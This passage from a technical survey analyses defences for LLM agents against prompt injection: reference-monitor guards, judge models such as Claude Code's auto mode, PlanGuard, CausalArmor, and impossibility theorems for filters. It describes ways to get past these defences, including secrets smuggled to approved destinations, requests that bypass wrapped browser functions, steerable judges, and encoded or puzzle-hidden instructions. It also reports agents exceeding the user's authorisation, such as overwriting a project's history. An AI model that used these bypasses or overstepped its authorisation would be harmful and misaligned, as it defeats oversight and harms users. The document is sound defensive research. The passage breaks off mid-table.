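ceLLMate uses finer categories. The website's developers, or someone else the user trusts, publish a map from web requests to named actions such as viewing the basket or placing an order. A policy can then allow one order of up to $50, with the guard reading the total from the checkout page. This would catch the second order, though not the wrong pair. It also needs somebody to write the map for each website and keep it up to date, which Lan and Kaul's design does not.

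The guard's list of sites restricts where data can go. In *Silent Egress*, a similar list blocked every leak in 30 runs, though every leak was aimed at a domain clearly not on the list. Two thirds of such attacks still succeeded when the model's instructions included a warning, so the list is the better control. But Lan and colleagues note that lists are less reliable in practice, because an attacker may be able to use a legitimate site on the list.

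A harmful request can also go to an approved destination. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) studied a coding agent whose job included uploading a status report to an approved service. A strict sandbox with no network access prevented every observed harm, but the agent then completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. When a separate program delivered the requests that a guard had approved, the uploads worked again, but so did attacks that put a secret into the upload, because the guard checked only the address.

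They sum this up as "destination authorization is not payload authorization". It applies equally to a check on sites and verbs.

Inspecting the contents helped, though not reliably. A filter that looked for whole lines of the secret file let every ordinary upload through, but it missed two attacks in the larger set. In a later experiment of twelve runs, the program accepted only the exact report it expected. This stopped both attacks but also blocked both harmless reports, because their formatting differed slightly. In four further runs, the program ignored such differences, which let the harmless reports through and still stopped the attacks. These were very few runs on a single model, but a working payload check needed a precise description of the permitted message here. That is possible for an agent that uploads the same report every day, but usually not for one that fills in forms on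 unfamiliar websites.

### Requests that the guard never sees

Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor was that nothing can bypass it. Lan and Kaul's guard wraps two browser functions that scripts use to exchange data with a server, `fetch()` and `XMLHttpRequest`, so code that calls either one reaches the guard's check first.

A page can also send data without those two functions. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy*, part of a standard reference for web developers, lists seven interfaces controlled by a browser setting that restricts the connections scripts can open. The guard wraps two of them. Browsers also make requests when they load images, open frames or move to another page. Chromium's *declarative net request* (2017), which defines an interface that lets extensions block traffic, distinguishes more than a dozen types of request, and MDN puts `fetch()` and `XMLHttpRequest`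 together in one type. Lan and Kaul's own example of a data leak in their list of threats uses neither function.

How much this matters depends on how the agent acts. If every action is a request that the extension sends through one of the wrapped functions, the coverage may be complete. If the agent clicks buttons as a person would, the website's code sends the request by whatever means its developers chose. A traditional order form, for example, submits the order as a page navigation, which calls neither function. The guard also checks each plan before the extension carries it out, but the third invariant covers every action with side effects, so the guarantee must also assume that all of them pass through the wrapper.

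The wrapper's coverage and its resistance to tampering both depend on where the extension runs it. Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts* explains that an extension's scripts normally run in an "isolated world", where they can change their own JavaScript environment without affecting the page's. A wrapper installed there would miss calls made by the page. An extension can instead run code in the page's own environment, but the wrapper would then share that environment with scripts the attacker may have written, which would put Anderson's requirement of tamper-proofing in doubt. In a discussion of this option, Mozilla's *Support execution world MAIN in `scripting.executeScript()` and content_scripts*, a developer warns that an extension cannot trust anything that comes out of the page's environment. Lan and Kaul do not say which environment they use.

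Checking requests lower down, in the browser or the network, avoids much of this. ceLLMate intercepts web requests at the browser level, whichever click or script caused them. Meng and colleagues compare three places to intercept requests. A firewall or proxy outside the browser has the most authority, but it is coarse and may affect unrelated traffic. A modified browser gives the strongest control, but someone has to maintain it. An extension is easy to install and can monitor a great deal of traffic, provided no other extension interferes with the same requests. They chose the extension and left out WebSockets, connections that stay open and often carry messages in a format private to each website. Their coverage is therefore also incomplete, but the gap is smaller and they identify it.

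### What the design does achieve

Lan and Kaul's guard supports a real guarantee once the missing assumptions are added. If the scope is read-only and the page cannot change it, every request passes through the guard, and the browser, the extension and the operating system work correctly, then the agent submits no POST or DELETE request and contacts no site outside the list. This holds whatever the page contains and however the planner interprets it. If the shop takes orders only by POST, no review can make the agent buy the earphones, even if neither the scanner nor the planner recognises the attack.

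The guarantee does not cover what the agent tells the user, or data sent to a listed site in a GET request. It is still useful for the many tasks that only require reading, and none of the judge models could provide it.

Lan and Kaul propose handling the remaining risk by asking the user to confirm when the planner finds the input ambiguous. The planner would then decide when to ask, and if a page caused it to classify the task as a purchase, it would have no ambiguity to flag. It would be safer to start every task as read-only and have ordinary code ask the user before any change to read-write. The user would then have to confirm every task that involves writing, even when she had requested the write herself.

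## Judge models as an assumption of the guarantee

Lan and Kaul's guard is deterministic code, but it enforces a scope that a language model chose after reading the page. Many other defences similarly depend on a judge model. A proof about any such defence must assume that the judge is correct, as part of A, the assumptions about the trusted base. How useful the proof is then depends on what the judge decides and what it reads.

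### Four jobs for a judge

Suppose we want to prove that the earphone agent never places an order the user did not ask for. The assumption we need to make about the judge depends on what the judge does.

| What the judge does | What the proof has to assume |
| --- | --- |
| Filters content | For every review a customer could post, the filter removes whatever would make the agent order |
| Assigns labels | The judge never labels a customer's words as coming from the shop or the user |
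| Writes or selects the policy | When the user asks for a comparison, the policy never permits an order |
| Approves the action | The judge refuses every order the user did not ask for |

Filtering needs a very broad assumption, because the assumption must cover every text a stranger could write. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, a filter that checks the input token by token and deletes the tokens it flags as injected instructions. It detects them using the attention scores of the agent's own model, which measure how strongly each token of the answer draws on each token of the input. Rennervate did better than 15 other defences in the paper's tests, which included attackers with full access to the model. These are good measurements, but they don't establish the assumption in the table.

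Labels are often ordinary bookkeeping, but Narisetty and colleagues class RTBAS, a defence that checks labels before each tool call, as only partly deterministic because one of its screeners is a language model. A judge that has to infer who wrote each part of the shopping page from the wording is relying on text the attacker controls.

A judge that sets the policy has an easier job than one that approves actions, because it may have to be right only once per task and can finish before the agent opens a page. Not every design takes advantage of this. The model that writes Progent's rules, for example, can also revise them after reading tool results. For a judge that approves actions, such as Chrome's critic, assuming that the judge is correct means assuming the security property itself, so the proof is circular.

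### The conditional bound

Suppose the guard is sound whenever the judge is right. Let H be the event that a run does harm, and E the event that the judge errs at least once during the run. Every harmful run then contains an error, so for a request u and page text x

P(H | u, x) ≤ P(E | u, x) = e(u, x)

The chance of harm in a run is at most the chance that the judge errs at least once in that run. A judge with a 0.1% chance of error on each of 50 verdicts could err in up to 5% of runs. The chance of harm may be much lower, because the agent's model may not follow an injection that the judge missed.

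A test estimates the average of e(u, x) over the attacks in the test. An adaptive attacker chooses x, so the guarantee needs the worst case instead:

P(H | u) ≤ max e(u, x), taken over every x in X

For a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same input, e(u, x) is either 0 or 1. The maximum is 0 if the judge is right about every review anyone could post, and 1 if it is wrong about even one. A judge that errs on one review in a thousand has an average error of 0.1% but a worst-case error of 1. A judge that samples its verdicts can have a worst-case error between 0 and 1, but the attacker can post the same review again for another chance at a wrong verdict.

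A defence's average performance can be far better than its worst case. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, studied agents that keep a memory between sessions, where a malicious document could lead the agent to email confidential material to an attacker days later. One defence, a small classifier, had scored 100% on its twelve held-out test examples but failed to remove the malicious document in all 360 runs. Twelve examples are too few to show much, but a larger test set without a document like this one would not have revealed the failure either. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues exploited the same gap between average and worst case in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), where they defeated twelve published defences with adaptive attacks.

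### Judges that are mistaken and judges that an attacker can steer

If the judge never sees x, its error depends only on the request, and the maximum over x disappears. Users write the requests, so the right measure is the average error over a sample of real requests, which an attacker cannot increase. The model that selects permissions in ceLLMate is a judge of this kind. It sometimes picks the wrong permissions, but a hostile website cannot make it do so more often.

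A judge that reads the page is steerable, so the maximum over x stays in the bound.

Approving actions falls between these cases, because the judge has to see the action, which the agent may have chosen after reading something malicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge for the company's coding agent that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the tools' outputs, where an injection would be, and the agent's explanations, which could persuade the judge to make a bad decision.

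The attacker can now reach the judge only through the proposed action. An order for a numbered product leaves little room for an attack, but an email or a long shell command leaves more. Hiding the agent's messages and the tool results also helped Anthropic's judge catch more actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Hiding the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the judge then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

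The judge can still be wrong. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped without any attacker involved. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. When one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the judge treated the request as consent to overwrite the project's history.

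A judge's isolation also depends on the "user's request" coming from the user. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user can be tricked into pasting untrusted text. The request can also come from another model. When Claude Code hands part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, and everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the judge at the handover, when the judge can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote.

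### Why miss rates do not multiply

Suppose an attack has to get past two judges, either of which can block it. If M₁ and M₂ are the events that each judge misses it, then

P(M₁ and M₂) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁)

Multiplying the judges' separate miss rates replaces P(M₂ | M₁) with P(M₂), which is correct only if the misses are independent. Without independence, the most one can say is

P(M₁ and M₂) ≤ min(P(M₁), P(M₂))

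Two judges together miss as many attacks as the better judge alone if every attack that gets past the better judge also gets past the other. Two judges that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but they could miss the full 5%. An adaptive attacker makes joint misses more likely by searching for texts that fool both.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that makes it possible to check on real data whether judges' errors are independent, with a person as one of the judges. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and a plainly dangerous command replaced one of the approval requests each tester saw. The testers missed it 86.4% of the time, and auto mode's judge missed 11.0% of the same commands. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 9.5%. The published counts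 imply that both missed 110 of the 1,053, or 10.4%, which is nearly the judge's own rate. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the judge caught but only 5% of those it missed, so human review would have helped least with the commands that the judge missed.

Similar detectors can all miss the same attack. Besides the classifier, Leong tested two language-model judges, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the same malicious document. Neither ever flagged it, so combining all three detectors would not have helped.

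A second judge can increase the number of misses if it can overrule the first. Auto mode's judge first runs a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower stage that reconsiders only what the filter blocked.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 cases) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

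This is probably a sensible trade for a coding tool. But the slower stage makes the agent usable, not safer.

Anthropic says that auto mode's judge and a separate probe, which scans incoming content for injections, "compound". The probe only adds a warning to what the agent reads, so a detected attack can still continue, and Anthropic's post gives no rate for attacks that beat both layers. Testing the whole system is better than multiplying the layers' separate miss rates. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the company's latest models with the safeguards off, so there were almost no successful attacks left for the judge to stop. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, not against the judge.

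### When the judge does not answer

A judge can also fail to return a verdict. The call may time out, the server may return an error, or the reply may not fit the expected format. A system fails open if it then lets the text or action through, and fails closed if it blocks.

The small language-model judge in Leong's main experiment failed open. After a timeout, a server error or an unreadable reply, the software treated the document as harmless and passed it to the agent. In a design like this, E has to include every missing verdict. A has to state that the judge answers in time and in the right format on every page an attacker could write, because an attacker who can't mislead the judge may still be able to make it fail.

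When a judge fails closed, a missing verdict blocks the action. Missing verdicts then reduce utility instead of weakening the security bound, since a page that makes the judge fail stops the agent. Claude Code's auto mode fails closed, according to *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, a post on a personal blog. When the judge blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why and lets it try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and asks the user, which limits how often a hijacked agent can try again.

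Labels can also fail open. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES, which tracks labels through an agent's work, treats data as trusted if its label was forgotten.

### What PlanGuard's intent verifier contributes

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) reports that its defence cut attack success from 72.8% to 0.0% on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 injection cases. The 72.8% is for an agent instructed to obey commands in tool results, so that the model's own caution would not hide the effect of the defence. The paper credits architectural constraints that it describes as deterministic, but the defence also relies on the verdicts of two language models.

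The first is a planner that sees only the user's request u and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a list R of the calls that the task should need. When the agent proposes a call a, ordinary code compares it with the list. An exact match goes ahead, and a call to a tool that isn't on the list fails. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, the code asks the other model, the intent verifier V, whether the difference is harmless. The rule is therefore to allow a if

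a ∈ R, or tool(a) ∈ tools(R) and V(u, R, a, r) = true

where r is the reasoning that the agent wrote before the call.

The verifier can only allow calls that the code would otherwise block, so it cannot reduce attack success. Gong and Deng show its effect by comparing the system with a version that has no verifier.

| | Rules alone | Rules and verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success | 0.0% | 0.0% |
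| False alarms, direct-harm set | 27.00% | 0.97% |
| False alarms, data-theft set | 38.01% | 3.28% |

They are right to credit the architecture for the 0.0%. But without the verifier, the agent would raise a false alarm in about a third of harmless cases, and hardly anyone would use it. The practical system therefore includes the verifier, which the InjecAgent benchmark probably didn't test much. InjecAgent uses 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attacks, so most attacks would call a tool missing from the list, and the code would block them before they reached the verifier.

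An attacker can also steer the verifier, because it reads the arguments and reasoning of an agent that has read the untrusted content. Gong and Deng reply that the attacker would have to make the agent copy a persuasive text into an argument, and that format checks would reject such a text in a date or an amount. That's reasonable for dates and amounts, but the body of an email and the agent's reasoning have no format to check. Gong and Deng did not test an attack on the verifier.

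The planner gives PlanGuard a guarantee for some tasks. Gong and Deng call it "mathematically impossible" for untrusted content to influence the planner's list, which is true as long as the user's request contains none. If the user asks for a comparison and the planner lists no ordering tool, no review can cause an order. But if she asks the agent to buy the best pair, the list cannot specify which pair in advance. The order will then differ from anything on the list, and only the verifier can block a wrong one. Gong and Deng acknowledge the same gap for the request "Pay the bill in the email".

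### The case for judges

A judge model can be useful even if it can't support a proof. The alternative is often a person who has stopped reading the permission requests. Claude Code's users, for example, approve 97% of them. In the experiment with paid testers, the judge caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The company was evaluating its own product, a model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so the judge may not account for all of the difference. Automatic review also did better in the Trajectory Labs test of a competitor's product, OpenAI's Codex, where attack success against GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 19.03% with full access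 to 5.83% with automatic review.

Judges also cover harms that nobody has written a rule for. Anthropic describes a user who told the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent looked through the jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. A rule that permits deleting jobs would allow this, while a rule that forbids all deletions would also block the one the user asked for. In the earphone task, a judge might notice that the agent is about to buy a pair with terrible reviews, but a guard that checks sites and request types cannot.

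Leong's results also support judges. Removing the tool that reads the agent's memory stopped the attack on eight of nine models, but three other models got around the removal by finding the original document again. The small judges stopped nothing, but three large models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged the malicious document in all 50 trials, with no false alarms on harmless ones. A judge that checks every retrieved document would also check the original document when the agent retrieves it again. Leong did not test that defence in a working agent, and all 50 trials used the same document.

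A judge is safest when it can only block actions. If ordinary code already guarantees that the agent cannot place an order, a judge that can veto further actions doesn't weaken that guarantee, whatever its error rate. Its mistakes can only make the agent less useful, by blocking legitimate actions. PlanGuard's verifier can allow actions that would otherwise be blocked, so its mistakes can let an attack through.

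### What a certificate can promise

Certified robustness is a proof that a classifier's verdict will not change if an attacker alters the input within stated limits. One known construction covers text added at the end. The filter runs a fixed classifier on the review and on every version with up to d tokens cut from the end, and blocks the review if the classifier flags any of them. If the classifier flags a text z and an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end to disguise it, one of the shortened versions is z, so the filter still blocks the review. The proof requires only that the classifier always give the same verdict on z.

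This is a worst-case guarantee, but it starts from a text that the classifier already flags. It doesn't cover an attacker who writes a new review from scratch, or one who rewords z throughout, even if the meaning stays the same. The filter also needs d + 1 runs of the classifier, and it blocks a harmless review if the classifier flags any shortened version. If the developers retrain the classifier, they have to check again which texts it flags.

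Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, prove a bound for a whole agent. When the agent proposes a consequential action, a smaller model estimates how much the user's request and each piece of untrusted text contributed to that choice. If a piece of untrusted text outweighs the request by a set margin, a language model removes the instructions from it. The software then deletes the agent's reasoning since it read that text, and the agent chooses again. For a run of T steps with N malicious tools available, the theorem states

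P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × N × exp(−(β + γ))

β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when it sees no untrusted text, and γ measures how much more the cleaned text favours the right action than any malicious one. Both are differences in log-probability. Each malicious action is at most exp(−(β + γ)) times as likely as the right one, and adding these limits over the tools and steps gives the bound. With ten steps and five malicious tools, a 1% bound requires β + γ of about 8.5, which makes the right action about 5,000 times as likely as each malicious one.

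The derivation is correct, and Kim and colleagues report almost no successful attacks on two benchmarks, with little loss of utility. But they assume γ > 0. A guarantee requires this to hold for every review an attacker could write, after a model that has read the review has cleaned it. It must also hold for any review that the detector fails to flag, because unflagged reviews are not cleaned. The theorem therefore assumes that the attacker cannot steer the judges. The impossibility theorems concern whether a filter could satisfy such a condition on every text.

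## What the impossibility theorems about filters show

Several papers contain proofs that no filter can be right about every text. Each proof depends on assumptions about the texts, the filter or the model, and these determine whether the result applies to an agent reading a web page.

### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers. A wrapper is a function D that takes each prompt and gives the model either the same prompt or a rewritten one. A score f(x) measures how badly the model behaves on prompt x, and the prompt is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. They prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

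- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe prompt x.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt x.

The theorem also assumes that f is continuous, that some prompts score below τ and others above it, and that the space of prompts is connected (roughly, all in one piece).

The proof uses the edge of the safe region, which exists because the space is in one piece. A prompt z on that edge is not safe but has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, so f(z) = τ because f is continuous. The wrapper D leaves the nearby safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, so it leaves z unchanged too. Then f(D(z)) = τ, which is not below τ, so the wrapper is not complete.

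Bhatt and colleagues verified the theory in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so the premises and definitions, especially the definition of completeness, deserve more scrutiny than the reasoning. The proof shows that some prompt scores exactly τ, but the researchers acknowledge that this is harmless if the model's behaviour at τ is benign.

The failure can be narrow. For example, suppose the prompts are the points on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's score equals its position, and τ = 0.5.

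| Wrapper | Continuous? | Leaves safe prompts unchanged? | Scores after the wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D(x) = x if x < 0.5, otherwise 0 | Yes, except at 0.5 | Yes | All below 0.5 |
| D(x) = 0 | Yes | No | All 0 |
| D(x) = min(x, 0.5) | Yes | Yes | At most 0.5 |
| D(x) = min(x, 0.49) | Yes | Except between 0.49 and 0.5 | At most 0.49 |

Bhatt and colleagues use wrappers like the first two to show that the theorem does not hold without its premises. The third wrapper fails only because completeness requires scores strictly below 0.5. The fourth makes every output safe, but it changes the riskiest safe prompts, by less than 0.01.

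This fourth wrapper is a problem for their claim that the impossibility still holds when a wrapper may change safe scores by up to ε. Their relaxed theorem shows only that some prompt still scores at least τ − ε after rewriting. A score of τ − ε is safe, so the theorem doesn't rule out a complete wrapper.

A stronger theorem shows that some prompts stay strictly above τ, but only if the score rises steeply at the edge of the safe region compared with how fast the wrapper can lower it. Bhatt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 82 cells that maps the behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Their wrapper moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which the score falls fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. Wrappers that moved prompts towards safer cells left none unsafe once they could move prompts a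 distance of eight cells, although these wrappers were not continuous. The experiment is consistent with the theorem, but it gives little reason to think that a sensible filter would fail.

### Prompts are strings, and filters can refuse

Real prompts are finite strings of tokens, and no prompt lies halfway between "order this pair" and "order this pear". If distance is the number of edits that turn one string into another, any two different strings are at least one edit apart. Every function on such a space is continuous, but the space is not connected, so the theorem does not apply.

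Bhatt and colleagues reply that for any finite set of scored prompts, there is a continuous score on a connected space that agrees with it. That is true, but the prompt z in the proof may then be one of the points added to fill the gaps between the prompts. Nobody can post such a point as a review, so a filter does not have to handle it.

Filters don't have to be continuous either. A filter can flag a malicious review and replace it with a fixed notice, yet pass an almost identical review unchanged. In their introduction, Bhatt and colleagues include classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure they study, but their statement of scope excludes discrete classifiers and systems that may reject an input. They are right to exclude these, which make up most of the filters in use.

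They also prove a version for finite sets, which needs no continuity. Suppose D leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe. For any unsafe prompt u, D(u) is safe, so D(D(u)) = D(u). A complete filter therefore has to map two different prompts, u and D(u), to the same output.

This is no obstacle to a filter that refuses, because it refuses by merging different inputs into one output. A thousand different malicious reviews can all become "review removed". The model then cannot tell which one it would have read, which is the purpose of the filter. Bhatt and colleagues describe this loss of information as how the defence works, not as a failure. Anyone who wants to investigate attacks therefore has to record the reviews before the filter replaces them.

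Refusal creates a more practical problem when the user needs the text. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model can avoid obeying an injected instruction by treating it as data or by dropping it. If the user asked for a translation of the review, dropping the instruction leaves part of the review untranslated, but a benchmark that measures only security counts both responses as successes. Their study covers 1,168 test cases and 48 configurations. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs*, the conference paper on the study, reports that the strongest defences often achieve their security by aggressively suppressing injected text.

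The theorem does not cover checks on actions, because D only changes what the model reads. Bhatt and colleagues extend the result to a pipeline with tools, but they assume that the whole pipeline returns every safe input unchanged, which is not true of an agent that turns a page of reviews into a recommendation.

### What no program can decide

The trilemma places no limit on how hard D is to compute. On a finite set of strings, a perfect filter always exists as a mathematical function, but a developer can use it only if they can write a program that computes it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a preprint from Santa Clara University, examines when such a program can exist.

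They consider a program that reads a model's output and blocks or passes it. They call it a guard, but this report calls it a filter because it judges text. Let B be the set of forbidden strings. A filter is exact if it blocks every string in B and passes every other string. They prove that if the model can produce every finite string, an exact filter exists if and only if B is decidable, meaning that some program can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given string is in B.

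A program that decides whether a string is forbidden can serve as the filter. Conversely, someone with an exact filter can use it to decide whether a string w is forbidden. They try prompts and random seeds until the model produces w, then give w and its prompt to the filter, which either blocks w as forbidden or allows it.

If B is undecidable, every filter is wrong about infinitely many strings, because a list of exceptions could correct any finite number of errors. A filter that blocks everything in B must then also block infinitely many permitted strings.

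The undecidable policies come from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether its results have a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Amer and colleagues prove a version about the actions that programs perform. Suppose B contains every program that would ever place an order. For any computation M, someone can write a program that runs M, does nothing else meanwhile, and places an order if M finishes. An exact filter for B could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve.

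The argument applies only if the computations have no limit on time or memory. If the maximum number of steps a program can take can be worked out from its text, the filter can run the program for that long and see what it does. A limit on the length of outputs also makes an exact filter possible in principle, because a finite table can hold all the verdicts. For an undecidable policy, no single method produces the right table for every length limit, but it may still be possible to construct the table for a particular limit.

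Unlike a filter on a model's outputs, a filter on reviews checks text written by the attacker, so it doesn't matter which strings the model can produce. But whether a review is harmful still depends on how the agent reacts to it. Amer and colleagues prove undecidability for an idealised reader that carries out any program encoded in a message, exactly and without limits. They state that reading documents does not by itself make an agent such a reader. If an agent has a fixed limit on its steps and memory, the problem is decidable, because a filter could in principle simulate the agent on each review with every possible random seed, though this would take far too much computation to be practical.

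Amer and colleagues also state that their theorem gives no positive lower bound on average error. If outputs come from a fixed probability distribution, then for any δ > 0, some finite list of outputs covers more than 1 − δ of the probability. A filter that passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one with probability below δ. Building this filter still requires working out which outputs on the list are permitted.

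So a filter for an undecidable policy can be wrong about infinitely many strings and still almost never make a mistake in ordinary use. But if a fraction α of uses come from attackers, each of these uses gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least ασλ, however low the average error.

### Outputs that only the recipient can read

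Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already applied Rice's theorem to filters on outputs that describe programs. They acknowledged that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, and added a second theorem for outputs of limited length.

That theorem assumes that the model can apply any reversible text transformation the user specifies, such as a cipher. It also assumes that the filter has no information about which transformations the recipient can reverse, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden for anyone who can decode it.

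For any output p that the filter is meant to permit and any forbidden text y, some reversible transformation turns y into p, and the recipient might know how to reverse it. The filter therefore has to forbid p as well, so the only consistent policies are to forbid every output or none.

The proof allows transformations that would be useless to an attacker, such as a private code that turns the word "yes" into a complete set of instructions. Anyone who has that code already has the instructions. A general cipher that works on any text is a more realistic concern.

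For agents, this matters more for leaks than for purchases. A hijacked agent might send the user's address encoded so that only the attacker can read it, and a filter could find nothing wrong with the message. An encoded order would fail, because the shop accepts orders only in its own format.

Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result does not cover a filter that has access to both the input and the output. They also propose restricting outputs to a finite list of approved templates, such as a meeting request with blanks for the sender, date and topic. Designers can check every template in advance, but the agent can send only the kinds of message the designers thought of.

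### Filters that are too slow

An exact filter may exist but take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove results of this kind using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to write but take a set amount of time to solve. In the version they use, the solver has to compute

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

by squaring r and taking the remainder t times in a row. Whoever wrote the puzzle knows the prime factors of n and can use a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that nobody else can, even with many computers working in parallel, but this is an assumption and not a theorem.

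Ball and colleagues construct ordinary-looking prompts that hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, and a model that finds the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it can distinguish these prompts from harmless ones only slightly better than by guessing. The construction requires harmless prompts to vary enough that a prompt can encode a puzzle and still look like one of them.

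They prove further results for other kinds of filter.

| Filter | What the proof assumes |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt filter much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the model solves them |
| Any efficient prompt filter | Standard encryption works, and the model holds a secret key that lets it read the attacker's hidden instructions |
| Output filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and a specially constructed standard determines what counts as harm |
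| Filter that rewrites prompts | A hidden watermark can survive the filter's edits |

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be contrived. An ordinary shopping agent has no routine for extracting puzzles from the wording of reviews. The model with a secret key is even further from the usual threat model for prompt injection, in which the attacker does not control the model.

The result about rewriting is relevant to defences like CausalArmor, which uses a language model to clean suspicious text. Cleaning will not remove a hidden instruction that can survive every edit the cleaner is allowed to make. Deleting the whole text avoids this problem.

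Ball and colleagues' theorems show that no fast prompt filter works for every possible model, because it would fail on the one they construct. A filter designed for one particular model might still work, so the theorems don't support their broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe.

### What follows for a pipeline

Under the assumptions of the theorems about computation, inspecting content cannot by itself provide a universal guarantee. A developer who claims one has to explain which assumption fails for their system, and then prove that the filter is correct for that particular model. None of the theorems, however, proves that every filter must fail for a particular agent that reads reviews of limited length.

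Amer and colleagues prove that, for a restricted set of actions, a program that checks the agent's actions can be exact where a filter cannot. This program, which they call a monitor, stops the agent whenever its next action is on a list H of forbidden actions. It prevents every action on the list and never stops an agent that would not have performed one. It only has to recognise an action when the agent attempts it, not predict what a text will cause. If H contains submitting an order, the agent cannot order earphones, whatever the review contains.

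This proof also assumes that someone has specified the forbidden actions precisely, and that the monitor checks every action and can stop it. These assumptions are close to Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, and code can meet them without interpreting the page.

The monitor can also take earlier actions into account. Glukhov and colleagues warn that an attacker can assemble something forbidden from several permitted outputs, and actions can combine in the same way. A limit of £50 per order would allow ten orders of £50, but a monitor that applies the limit to a running total can stop the second order.

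The difficulty returns when a permitted action can be harmful because of its content. If the agent may email a colleague, a monitor can check the address exactly, but if the policy also forbids emails with certain meanings, the monitor has to judge the text before the agent sends it. Amer and colleagues prove that if the policy on the text is undecidable, no monitor can do this exactly.

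## The argument for enforcing security where actions are executed

If code can check actions exactly but cannot check texts exactly, it makes sense to enforce security where an agent's actions take effect. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
2. The harms at issue require an action.
3. Every action passes a point outside the model.
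4. Someone can state a policy for that point without trusting the model.

If all four are true, a guard at that point prevents the harms even after an injection has taken over the model, and it does not need to identify which texts are malicious.

### Whether models separate instructions from data

The main evidence for the first premise comes from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), in which Zverev and co-authors introduced a score for how well a model separates the two and tested nine leading models of the time. None had a dedicated mechanism for this, and putting the instructions in the developer's part of the input and the data in the user's part was not an adequate substitute. Prompt engineering, automatic prompt optimisation and fine-tuning also failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and was still very useful.

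Narisetty and colleagues conclude that developers cannot enforce the separation inside a model at all, but their experiment does not show that much. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a remedy that was not among the three. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so the same word has different numbers as data than as an instruction. Developers can add the rotation to an existing model without repeating its pretraining, and these models score better on separation even without safety training.

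The argument needs only the premise that nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore an instruction in a review. Better scores don't provide that guarantee, because they only measure how models behaved in tests.

Perfectly separating instructions from data would not solve the problem either. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that most instructions in third-party content are harmless and that agents often need them, such as a request to log in before checkout. An agent that never acted on instructions in data would stop at the login request. To continue, it would have to decide which instructions to accept, and an attacker would try to influence that decision.

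### Harms done by text alone

The second premise holds for unwanted purchases but not for misleading summaries. If a dishonest review leads the agent to recommend a bad pair of earphones, the agent has harmed the user without submitting anything. Narisetty and colleagues note that a guard on actions does not prevent this, and expect the problem to grow as people act on more text written by agents. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes attacks on text output from what its guard defends against, along with attacks that make an agent favour the attacker's product among valid options.

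Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, classified every attack that got past their own guard in tests with a fixed attack.

| Where the harm was | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
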